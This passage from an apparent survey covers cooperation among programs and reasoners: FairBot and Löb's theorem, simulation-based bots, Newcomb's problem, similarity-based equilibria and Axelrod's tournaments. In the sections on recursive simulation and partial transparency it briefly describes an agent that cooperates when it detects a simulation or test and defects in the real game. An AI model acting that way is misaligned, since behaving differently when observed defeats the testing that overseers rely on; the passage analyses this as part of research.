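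CliqueBot makes this problem worse because it cooperates only if both players submit exactly the same text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the two programs will defect if a comment is added to one copy, even though the comment doesn't change how that copy runs. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but somebody would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it. A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, however it is written.

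### Cooperating when there is a proof

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so a player facing it can't earn more than 40.

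When two FairBots play each other, both cooperate, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict the outcome. About 95 percent guessed that the proof searches would fail and both programs would defect.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let C be any statement. If a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if C is provable, then C is true", it can prove C itself. So it can prove this conditional only for statements it can prove anyway, which is surprising because one might expect a reliable system to be able to prove it for every C. Gödel's result that such a system can't prove its own consistency is the special case in which C is a contradiction (Levine, 2026, *Math for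 AI Safety*).

For the two FairBots, let C be "both programs cooperate". The system can see from their code that if C has a proof, each program will find the proof it needs and cooperate. It can therefore prove "if C is provable, then C is true", and by Löb's theorem it can prove C. The proof of the theorem relies on a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If this sentence is provable, then C is true." Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences. The argument then has four steps:

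1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable. Combining this with Ψ itself gives a proof of C.
2. If C has a proof, the FairBots cooperate. So if Ψ is provable, C is true.
3. The conclusion of step 2 is exactly what Ψ states, so the first two steps amount to a proof of Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, step 1 gives a proof of C. The programs find it and cooperate.

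The two programs don't have to be copies. Let A be "the first cooperates" and B "the second cooperates". The first program's code guarantees that A is true if B is provable, and the second program's code guarantees that B is true if A is provable. So if "A and B" is provable, both A and B are true, and Löb's theorem again implies that both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or search for proofs from different axioms.

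FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could earn 10 more points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by requiring a second proof, that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. The second proof has to come from a stronger system, which adds to Peano arithmetic the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. Peano arithmetic can't prove that this search fails, since doing so would prove its own consistency.

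### Short proofs and surprising pairs

A real program can't search forever. Critch and colleagues therefore study DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a version of FairBot that considers only proofs of up to k characters. If k is 10, DUPOC defects even against a program that always cooperates, because no proof that the program cooperates is that short. A billion characters, about 200,000 pages, would be plenty for such a simple fact. Two copies of DUPOC cooperate if k is large enough, but nobody has worked out how large it must be, and Levine lists this as an open problem.

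Finding the proof also takes a lot of computation. If a program tries all strings in alphabetical order, the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues note that two programs could finish in a fraction of a second if both tried the right proof first. But the right proof depends on how the programs are written, so their designers would have to give up some of the freedom that made FairBot better than CliqueBot. And if the other program is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about it.

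People are bad at predicting what two programs will do, even when they can read both. CUPOD cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect on each other if k is large, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than DUPOC. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. A parallel argument explains why two copies of DUPOC cooperate.

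Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated, but couldn't prove it. Duclaux and colleagues proved it for the proof system they use. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code produces CUPOD, and the same swap turns any proof in this system into another valid proof of the same length. Each program's search for a proof therefore succeeds exactly when the other's does, so the two must make opposite moves. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, it must defect while CUPOD cooperates.

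Duclaux and colleagues also found an error in one of Critch and colleagues' examples, a program that defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, the other will defect". Critch and colleagues thought it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. But in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that the program defects would also prove the statement and make the program defect. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so given enough room to search, the program defects against everyone.

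### Cooperating after a simulation

A program can also find out what another will do by running it. If two programs each simulate the other and copy its move, however, the simulations never end. Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two of these meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates without simulating. Every earlier run in the chain then copies that move, so both real programs cooperate. If ε is 0.05, the chain contains 20 runs on average.

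ε can't be too high, because a defector benefits whenever the other program cooperates outright. In the running example, a program that always defects earns 50 with probability ε and 25 otherwise. This averages no more than 40 as long as ε is at most 0.6. Oesterheld (2022) reports a limit of 2/3 for payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.

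The limit of 0.6 follows from the grim trigger condition. A chain that ends with probability ε at each step works like a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. The probability that the chain continues, 1 − ε, must therefore be at least 0.40, the lowest δ that allows cooperation in the repeated game.

Players can cooperate without all choosing the same design. Oesterheld shows that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program will too, which is enough for Löb's theorem to apply. PrudentBot requires its opponent to always defect against an unconditional defector, but the simulating program sometimes cooperates outright with one. To cooperate with the simulating program, PrudentBot must be changed to require defection only with high probability. CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with any of these programs.

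### Three players and a shared source of chance

When three players use the simulating program and each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every run starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average. This is more than one for any ε below 1/2, so the number of simulations can grow without end.

A program could simulate just one of the others, chosen at random, but it might then not know whom to punish. In an example by Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 each choose between giving everyone 3 points and keeping 8 for themselves. Player 1 can take 3 points from either of them and give them to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. If only player 2 defects, it gets 11, or 8 if player 1 takes 3 away. Since 8 is still more than 6, player 3 has to defect as well to make player 2's defection unprofitable, which reduces player 2's payoff to 5. So if player 1 simulates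 only player 3 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 3 is the offender or is punishing player 2.

Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by letting all programs read the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to run. Each program simulates all the programs, including itself, but gives them the sequence with some of its first numbers removed, so the simulated programs run fewer levels. This guarantees that the simulations end, and every program has the full history of a simulated repeated game. These programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minmax payoff.

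Cooper and colleagues prove that programs relying on simulation without a shared source of chance can't achieve everything Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Such programs can still cooperate in some games. In the three-player example, each player's payoff is the sum of the separate effects of the three moves, and for games of this kind Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem that doesn't need shared chance. Nobody yet knows exactly which equilibria simulation can produce in other games.

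### Players who may be in a simulation

In a program game, the people who submit the programs make the strategic choices. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider AI agents that make strategic choices themselves and know that others can simulate them. Before two agents play a prisoner's dilemma, both see a simulation of themselves playing it. Only their moves in the real game count toward their payoffs.

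A single simulation doesn't help. Agents who have just watched a simulation know that they are real and that nobody will respond to their next move, so they defect. The simulated agents can't change this by cooperating. The situation resembles a two-round prisoner's dilemma in which only the second round counts.

Now suppose that the simulated agents also watch a simulation first, as do the agents inside that one, and so on. To keep this from continuing forever, each request for a simulation is set to fail with a probability of, say, 1 percent. Agents who have watched some simulations can no longer tell whether they are real or simulated. Defecting benefits them only if they are real, since a simulated agent's defection provokes defection at every level above it. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is equivalent to an infinitely repeated one, with the probability of another simulation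 in place of δ. The agents can therefore use the grim trigger to cooperate, but also to enforce an unfair deal.

All of this works only if the agents can't tell a simulation from reality, which Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge can be difficult to ensure. An agent that could tell the difference would cooperate in simulations and defect in reality.

### Twelve programs against each other

With so many designs, it matters how each program does against programs that aren't copies of it. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the results for twelve programs in the prisoner's dilemma and verified them with the proof checker Lean. The table shows five of these programs. Each entry lists the row program's move first, with C for cooperate and D for defect. The "tester" simulates the other program playing against an unconditional cooperator, then makes the move the other program made. DUPOC and CUPOD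 have the same, sufficiently large limit on proof length.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Tester | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| **Always defects** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| **Tester** | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| **DUPOC** | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | D, C |
| **CUPOD** | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, D | D, D |

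Twelve programs make 78 pairs, counting each program's match against itself. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of them. The other nine depend on an open question about the length of proofs. For example, one program defects only if it can prove that its opponent is CUPOD. Its search for a proof fails against DUPOC, so it cooperates. DUPOC can cooperate in return only if it proves that this search fails, and nobody knows whether that proof fits within the same length limit. Duclaux and colleagues assume that it doesn't unless they say otherwise.

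They then took eight of the twelve programs, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, and studied which would spread if the more successful ones became more common. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, as were full cooperation and a mixture in which both players cooperated 61 percent of the time. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one. But the outcome depends on which other programs are present. When Duclaux and colleagues added two more, one of which cooperated with everybody except DUPOC, the share of populations reaching full cooperation fell to 97.5 percent, because unconditional defectors gained from that program's cooperation and DUPOC didn't.

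### When programs can see only part of each other

Few real agents can read everything about each other. In a second set of experiments, Duclaux and colleagues replaced the opponent's code with a belief, a list of the programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. The more a program on the list resembles the real opponent, the higher its probability. Resemblance means either making the same moves against the eight programs or having similar code. (A program might also learn only how similar the other is to itself, which leads to the separate question of whether similarity alone can justify cooperation.)

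The transparency of such a belief is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that it removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Each program also has a level of caution. A program with caution 0.8 cooperates if its belief assigns at least 80 percent probability to opponents it would cooperate with. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Beliefs based on moves | Beliefs based on code |
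|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at these thresholds was abrupt. With caution 0.8 and beliefs based on moves, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation was an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling. If DUPOC does find the missing proofs in the open cases, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but with more cautious programs, full cooperation is also an equilibrium in separate ranges of low transparency.

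The less cautious programs need little information, but they can be exploited. A program that cooperates when it is 50 percent confident will sometimes cooperate with a defector that resembles a cooperator, which is the mistake Gauthier's q measures.

Whether players can cooperate also depends on what they reveal about their programs, not just how much. Suppose every player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player likes. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the equilibrium outcomes without randomisation are then exactly those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. For example, if the opponent can observe a program only on a set of test cases, a player can submit one that cooperates in the tests and defects in the actual game. The tests could therefore reveal a lot about the program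 without making cooperation possible.

### Learning to cooperate through coupled parameters

CliqueBot and FairBot follow explicit rules, but many modern programs are sets of adjustable numbers, or parameters, that training changes a little at a time. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, give each of two players one such number, θ₁ and θ₂. The first player cooperates with probability

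1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ + γθ₂))),

and the second does the same with the two numbers exchanged. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. If γ is 0, the players can't read each other at all. Each player repeatedly adjusts their own number in whichever direction raises their own payoff, a method called gradient ascent.

Suppose both numbers start at 0, so that both players cooperate half the time, and the payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Cooperating instead of defecting costs a player 2 points if the other cooperates and 1 point if the other defects, or 1.5 on average. If the other player cooperates instead of defecting, the first player gains 3 points when cooperating and 4 when defecting, or 3.5 on average. A small increase in a player's own number raises the other's probability of cooperating by γ times as much as their own. The increase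 therefore pays if 3.5γ is greater than 1.5, or γ > 3/7 ≈ 0.43. In general, the threshold is

γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S) = (g + ℓ) / (2 + g + ℓ).

Like the risk dominance threshold for repeated games, γ* depends on the sum of g and ℓ, because both calculations assume an opponent who is equally likely to make either move. In simulations of four games, the players switched from one outcome to the other close to the predicted value of γ. But the formula gives only the direction of the first steps from those equal probabilities. It doesn't show where the players will end up or whether that will be an equilibrium, which Todorov and colleagues check separately. The players gain from cooperating because the model makes each respond to the other, and they can't change γ or switch that response off.

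In a further experiment, a small neural network determined how each player's behaviour depended on the two numbers, and training adjusted the network as well. Cooperation then depends on how sensitive each player is to the other's number relative to their own. The players learned to cooperate when this ratio started at 1.5, well above the threshold, but not reliably when both sensitivities started at zero, even though the network could produce the necessary coupling. Gradient ascent follows only immediate gains, and without coupling a player who becomes more cooperative gets no extra cooperation in return. If the players first become sensitive only to their own numbers, defecting earns a higher payoff, and they may settle on it before any coupling develops.

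## Should similar reasoners cooperate because their choices match?

In a program game, a player who changes their program also changes what the other program does. Players who merely reason alike play once, without reading each other's programs, and know that neither's move affects the other's. According to the argument from matching reasoning, they should cooperate anyway, because each can expect the other to reach the same answer.

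### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

*Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints a 1983 magazine column about a prisoner's dilemma that Hofstadter sent to twenty friends. Each friend chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied against each of the nineteen others. The payoffs were T = $5, R = $3, P = $1 and S = $0. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected, while a lone defector would get $95.

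Hofstadter thought that purely rational players would all cooperate. He reasoned that a valid argument convinces every rational thinker, just as two schoolchildren in distant towns who divide 507 by 13 both get 39. If reasoning alone settles the players' choices and they all face the same situation, they will all choose the same way. Either they all cooperate and get $57 each, or they all defect and get $19 each, and every player prefers $57.

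If two children work on the same arithmetic problem and one corrects an answer of 49 to 39, the correction doesn't change what the other child wrote, but it does change what the first child believes the other wrote. In the same way, players who conclude that they should cooperate learn that the others have concluded this too, without influencing them. A player can't exploit the argument by defecting at the last moment, because the others would have thought of that as well. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they rely on each other's rationality, on each other's reliance on it, and so on.

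An opponent can accept that all rational players will make the same choice and reply that they will all defect. The dispute is over the next step, in which a player compares everyone cooperating with everyone defecting as if choosing between them. Philosophers have debated that step mainly through a different puzzle.

### Newcomb's problem

*Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici, 2023) describes Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A player may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, but players who take only the opaque box usually get $1,000,000,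 while those who take both usually get $1,000.

Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In his version, each prisoner can take $1,000 or decline it, and gets $1 million if the other declines. Each prisoner's choice serves as the prediction of the other's. The timing doesn't matter, and nobody needs to make a prediction, as long as some process outside the player's control gives evidence of what the player will do. Watching a replica of the player in the same situation would give such evidence, and another person in that situation is an imperfect replica.

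Two theories of rational choice give different answers to both problems. In evidential decision theory, a player calculates the expected payoff of each action using the probabilities they would assign if they learned they were taking it, so their choice can be evidence about a similar player's choice. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, so anything the player can't influence keeps the same probability whichever action they consider.

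### How similar must the players be?

Suppose that whichever move a player makes, the other makes the same move with probability m. An evidential reasoner expects mR + (1 − m)S from cooperating and mP + (1 − m)T from defecting. Cooperating is better when m(R − P) > (1 − m)(T − S), which gives

m > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

With Hofstadter's payoffs, the threshold is 5/(5 + 2) = 5/7, or about 0.71. In Lewis's version it is only 0.5005, because the thousand dollars is so small compared with the million, so even a poor replica can be similar enough. In rescaled payoffs the threshold is (1 + g + ℓ)/(2 + g + ℓ), which is always above one half.

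A causal reasoner defects at any value of m. Its move can't affect the probability that the other player cooperates, and defection is dominant, so it pays more whatever that probability is. This holds even if the reasoner is certain that the choices will match. If it expects both players to defect, switching to cooperation would yield $0 instead of $1, and if it expects both to cooperate, switching to defection would yield $5 instead of $3.

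Players can be almost certain to make the same move without meeting the evidential threshold, which applies to the probability of a match given each move. Suppose two players each defect with 99 percent probability for unrelated reasons. They make the same move 98 percent of the time, but if one cooperates, the chance that the other does too is still only 1 percent. In *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, Sobel (1991) maintains that some prisoner's dilemmas are not pairs of Newcomb problems, and Badici explains that Sobel had cases like this in mind. Badici replies that Lewis was concerned with players who reason alike, not players who merely happen to act alike.

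José Luis Bermúdez objects that players who know they are near-perfect replicas no longer face a real prisoner's dilemma. Badici answers that Lewis never required near-perfect replicas, and a threshold of 0.5005 supports this reply.

Evidential reasoners point out that, with Hofstadter's payoffs, they get $3 each when they play against their own copies, while causal reasoners get $1 each when they play against theirs. They add that someone playing an exact copy will never get $5 or $0, so the argument for defecting relies on outcomes that won't happen. Causal reasoners can reply that an evidential reasoner whose copy cooperates was already in a better position before choosing, and gave up $2 by not defecting. Lewis accepts that someone who cooperates with a similar player can expect cooperation in return, but he would still defect, however alike the players were.

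The two sides agree about what to do before the copies exist. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, notes that a common ancestor of two agents would want both to be disposed to cooperate with each other. Even a causal reasoner would choose this, because the ancestor's decision affects both moves. The two sides disagree about agents who are already in the game and have not committed themselves.

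### Equally bright players who think differently

Hofstadter told his friends that they were all about equally bright. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. If the friends had reasoned alike, all 20 would have made the same choice. Only 106 of the 190 possible pairs (56 percent) matched, and that includes matches that came about by chance.

Their reasons differed too. Robert Axelrod, who had studied cooperation in the repeated game, saw no reason to cooperate in a single play. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate but reasoned that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. Among the cooperators, one flipped a coin and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Equal intelligence is therefore not enough to justify cooperating. As Armstrong points out, causal reasoners won't cooperate in return, so cooperating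 with them in a single play would be foolish.

How similar the players must be also depends on what the other player does when the two don't match. The derivation above assumed that the other player then makes the opposite move, but they might instead always cooperate or always defect. The table shows the lowest probability of matching at which an evidential reasoner cooperates, for Hofstadter's payoffs and for the running example.

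| If the other doesn't match, they… | Threshold | Hofstadter | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| make the opposite move | (T − S)/((T − S) + (R − P)) | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| cooperate | (T − R)/(T − P) | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| defect | (P − S)/(R − S) | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

The middle row is the grim trigger condition, with the probability of matching in place of δ. In both cases, a player gives up T − R to avoid a possible loss of cooperation. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found that language models reasoning about a similar opponent most often made the assumption in the last row, and occasionally the one in the first row.

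Kundu and colleagues turn the idea into an equilibrium concept. Everyone follows the same strategy, and a player who considers switching assumes that each other player will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep the current strategy. If no switch looks profitable, the strategy is a b-similarity equilibrium. With b = 0 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and with b = 1 it is the strategy that gives the best outcome when everyone uses it. In the running example with R = 40, defection is the only equilibrium when b is below 0.40, cooperation is the only one when b is above 0.46, and both are equilibria in between.

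Larger groups need greater similarity for the same guarantee. With n players, a b-similarity equilibrium can fall short of the best uniform outcome by up to 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the range of a player's payoffs. At b = 0.95, the maximum shortfall is 5 percent of that range for a pair and 37 percent for a group of ten. For values of b between 0 and 1, some games have no b-similarity equilibrium.

Similarity can also spread doubt. Hofstadter describes a game in which twenty people each decide whether to press a button. Anyone who presses gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who refrained get nothing. This is a stag hunt, and refraining is worthwhile if the chance that all nineteen others refrain is above one tenth. If they decide independently, each must refrain with a probability of at least 89 percent to reach that threshold. But players who think alike will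 take their own hesitation as a sign that the others are hesitating too, which gives them more reason to press. Hofstadter calls this reverberant doubt and suspects that brighter players would succumb to it faster.

### Games without an obvious "same choice"

*Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2018) defines a superrational outcome as one in which everyone takes the same action and no other shared action would give anyone more. Every symmetric game has such an outcome, but it can be bad. If two players get 1 each for choosing differently and 0 for choosing alike, superrational players who don't randomise get nothing, although the game has equilibria in which both get 1. If they choose at random with equal probabilities, they each average 1/2.

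In an asymmetric game there may be no superrational outcome. Suppose two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other ballet. They get 2 and 1 if both go to the boxing, 1 and 2 if both go to the ballet, and nothing if they separate. Neither shared choice is best for both. Describing the options as "my favourite" and "your favourite" makes the game symmetric, but then two people who make the same choice end up in different places. If they both choose at random with the same probabilities, they average at most 0.75 each, less than the 1 either would get if both went to the other's favourite. Armstrong concludes that players who aren't identical must first agree on how to divide the gains, so they face a bargaining problem like Alice and Bob's.

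Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, extends superrationality to asymmetric games. The procedure removes every outcome that gives some player less than that player could guarantee, recalculates the guarantees from the outcomes that remain, and repeats. In the running example with R = 40, a player can guarantee 25 by defecting, which rules out the two outcomes where somebody gets 12. Cooperating now guarantees 40, which rules out mutual defection at 25 and leaves only mutual cooperation.

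The method also works in some asymmetric games. In one of Fourny's examples, the Nash equilibrium gives the players 5 and 6, and the surviving outcome gives them 6 and 8. When an outcome survives, it is unique, and no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. But in some games no outcome survives. For example, in one game of Chicken, a driver gets 3 for going straight while the other swerves, 1 for swerving while the other goes straight, 2 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. Once the procedure removes the crash, going straight seems to guarantee 3, and no remaining outcome gives both drivers that much. Fourny also has to assume that players predict each other correctly and would still have done so if they had chosen differently.

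A more modest approach is to work out what players can rule out without assuming that the other's move is independent of their own. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass reject a move only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other move. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating can yield $3 and defecting can yield as little as $1, so cooperation passes this test. Fourny (2017) proves in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* that superrational outcomes of symmetric games always pass it. But defection passes too, so the test gives players no reason to prefer cooperation.

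Tohmé and Viglizzo instead ask what players would have to believe to choose superrationally. They give each player a type, which specifies the probabilities that player assigns to the other players' actions and types. Such a model can show which beliefs lead to cooperation, but players still need a reason to hold those beliefs.

Armstrong's reason is that some beliefs come true if both players hold them. If both believe that they will choose alike, both cooperate, and the belief is correct. The belief that they will make opposite choices is false if both hold it, because both then defect. Armstrong proposes that agents look for self-confirming beliefs and adopt them with anyone who will do the same. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the belief that they choose independently also confirms itself, since both players then defect. So the players still have to settle on the same belief, much as they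 have to settle on the same equilibrium in a repeated game.

### Cooperating on the strength of a similarity score

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) avoids the dispute between the two decision theories by considering the people who design the agents. Each designer submits a policy, which has no access to the other policy's code and receives only a number measuring how differently the two make the present decision. A designer who changes a policy also changes this number and so affects the other policy's move, an effect that even a causal reasoner would take into account.

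In their example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each designer chooses a threshold, and their policy cooperates if the number it receives is at or below that threshold. This number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If both designers choose a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate.

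Suppose one designer lowers the threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so that designer's policy cooperates 80 percent of the time and the other policy 90 percent. The designer saves 1 point in a fifth of cases but loses 3 points in a tenth, and so earns 2.9 instead of 3. Both choosing 1 is therefore an equilibrium. If each act of cooperation gave the other player only 1.5 points and still took 1 point from the cooperator, lowering the threshold would raise the designer's score. With this kind of noise, the equilibrium requires cooperation to give the other player at least twice what it takes from the cooperator.

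It is still an equilibrium for both designers to submit policies that always defect. Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, and it produces cooperation some of the time. Doubling the noise doesn't rule out cooperation, since the designers can double their thresholds. The shape of the noise matters more. If the noise has no upper limit, full cooperation would require policies that cooperate whatever number they receive, and a designer facing such a policy does better by defecting. With bell-shaped noise and a benefit exactly twice the cost, policies cooperate at most half the time in any equilibrium.

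With the right measure of difference, designers can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than their minmax payoff, just as they can when programs read each other's code. Some of these outcomes are very unequal, but more natural measures rule those out. Suppose the game is symmetric, each player's payoff is the sum of separate effects of the two moves, and the measure treats both players alike and tends to be lowest for exact copies. Suppose also that high values of the measure reveal little about the other policy. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best equilibrium then gives both players the same payoff, because a designer with the lower payoff could submit a copy of the other's policy.

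They also trained neural networks to play a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation had a payoff of −1 and mutual defection −5. In all 26 runs where the networks started from random settings and took turns adapting to each other, they generally ended up defecting against each other. In 28 other runs, the networks first practised cooperating with exact copies and defecting against random policies. They reached partial cooperation in 26 of these runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. Cooperating with similar policies is the best reply to a policy that does the same, but defecting is the best reply to almost any other policy. Networks without this practice therefore had nothing to gain by starting to cooperate.

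## Do learning and evolution lead agents to cooperate?

The networks that Oesterheld and colleagues studied rarely learned to cooperate unless they were first trained with copies of themselves. According to the argument from learning and selection, this initial training should be unnecessary, because cooperation will eventually prevail.

A learner changes its strategy in response to what happens to it. Under selection, individuals may keep one strategy for life, but those with higher payoffs leave more offspring or attract more imitators, so their strategies become more common. A population can therefore become more or less cooperative even if no individual learns from its own experience.

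### Axelrod's tournaments

Robert Axelrod, who saw no reason to cooperate in Hofstadter's single play, is best known for his work on the repeated game. *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes how he asked game theorists to submit programs and paired them all in matches of 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat won, and it won again in a second tournament whose entrants knew the first result. It never outscores its opponent within a match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won on total points because it cooperated profitably with every program that would cooperate.

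Axelrod argued that reciprocal cooperation is likely to evolve when individuals meet repeatedly. But a strategy's rank in a tournament depends on which other strategies enter. Suppose tit-for-tat, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector each play 200 rounds against each other and a copy of themselves, with the payoffs of the running example and R = 40. Tit-for-tat wins with 20,987 points to the defector's 20,025. If a second unconditional cooperator enters, the defector wins by 30,025 to tit-for-tat's 28,987.

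In 1987 Axelrod let strategies evolve in a computer. Each could remember three rounds, which allowed 2⁷⁰ strategies. Populations of 20 evolved for 50 to 150 generations. More successful strategies left more copies, and random mutations created new strategies. Strategies resembling tit-for-tat became common, but cooperation also collapsed and recovered. Kristian Lindgren found similar cycles in 1991, in simulations that ran for up to 90,000 generations.

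### Why no strategy stays on top

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can drive out any rare mutant. If u(s, t) is the payoff of strategy s against strategy t, then s is evolutionarily stable when, for every other strategy t,

u(s, s) > u(t, s), or u(s, s) = u(t, s) and u(s, t) > u(t, t).

Tit-for-tat fails this test. Unconditional cooperators earn as much as tit-for-tat players against either type of opponent, so selection doesn't remove them.

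Two kinds of mutant together can even reduce tit-for-tat's share of the population. Let R = 40 and δ = 0.9, so that two players who always cooperate expect 400 points each. One mutant, suspicious tit-for-tat, defects in the first round and then copies the other player. The other, tit-for-two-tats, defects only after two defections in a row. When tit-for-tat meets the suspicious mutant, they take turns defecting and tit-for-tat earns 300. Tit-for-two-tats ignores the first defection, so both players cooperate from then on and it earns 372. It does as well as tit-for-tat against everybody else, so it spreads as long as a few suspicious players are present.

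Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that a combination of mutants can invade any strategy that doesn't randomise, and that this casts doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions. When a strategy plays against itself, many situations never arise. One mutant can respond differently to such a situation without lowering its payoff against the original strategy. A second mutant can then create the situation and give the first mutant a higher payoff than it gives the original strategy.

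Mistakes can remove the weakness because they make every situation arise occasionally. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) showed that if players always have some chance of making a mistake, a strategy can be evolutionarily stable provided it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Constant defection meets this condition. In the running example, the rule that an offender does one round of penance also meets it when δ is above 0.46. Stability under mistakes therefore doesn't favour cooperation over defection.

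Mistakes also change which cooperative strategies do well. After one mistake, two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating in turn. "Win-stay, lose-shift" players repeat their last move if it earned 50 or R and switch if it earned 25 or 12. After a mistake, they both defect once and then both return to cooperation. But a constant defector exploits them every other round and averages 37.5 points a round in a long game. That is less than win-stay, lose-shift players earn against each other when R is 40, but more when R is 32.

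When players make no mistakes, populations can drift out of any equilibrium. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that if the game is likely enough to continue, there is always a mutant that earns as much as the incumbents, can spread by chance, and gives a second mutant an advantage. In a tit-for-tat population with R = 40 and δ = 0.9, the first mutant can be an unconditional cooperator. A defector earns 275 points from tit-for-tat and 500 from an unconditional cooperator, while tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators earn 400 from one another. Defectors can invade once chance has raised the share of unconditional cooperators above 56 percent.

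A population can escape constant defection in a similar way. Suspicious tit-for-tat behaves just like a constant defector in a population of defectors, so it can also spread by chance. Once its share exceeds 17 percent, a player who cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies the other player does better on average than the existing players. This player expects 372 points from suspicious tit-for-tat and about 225 from a defector, while the existing players earn 250 from each other.

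García and van Veelen simulated evolution among strategies of unlimited complexity and found that populations of 512 swung between cooperation and defection. They conclude that more sophisticated strategies won't end these cycles, and that the way new strategies arise has more influence on the amount of cooperation.

### Extortion

In 1987 and for long afterwards, researchers concentrated on strategies that reward cooperation fairly. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player who remembers only the last round can instead force an unequal division on the opponent. For very patient players in the running example with R = 40, one such strategy cooperates with these probabilities:

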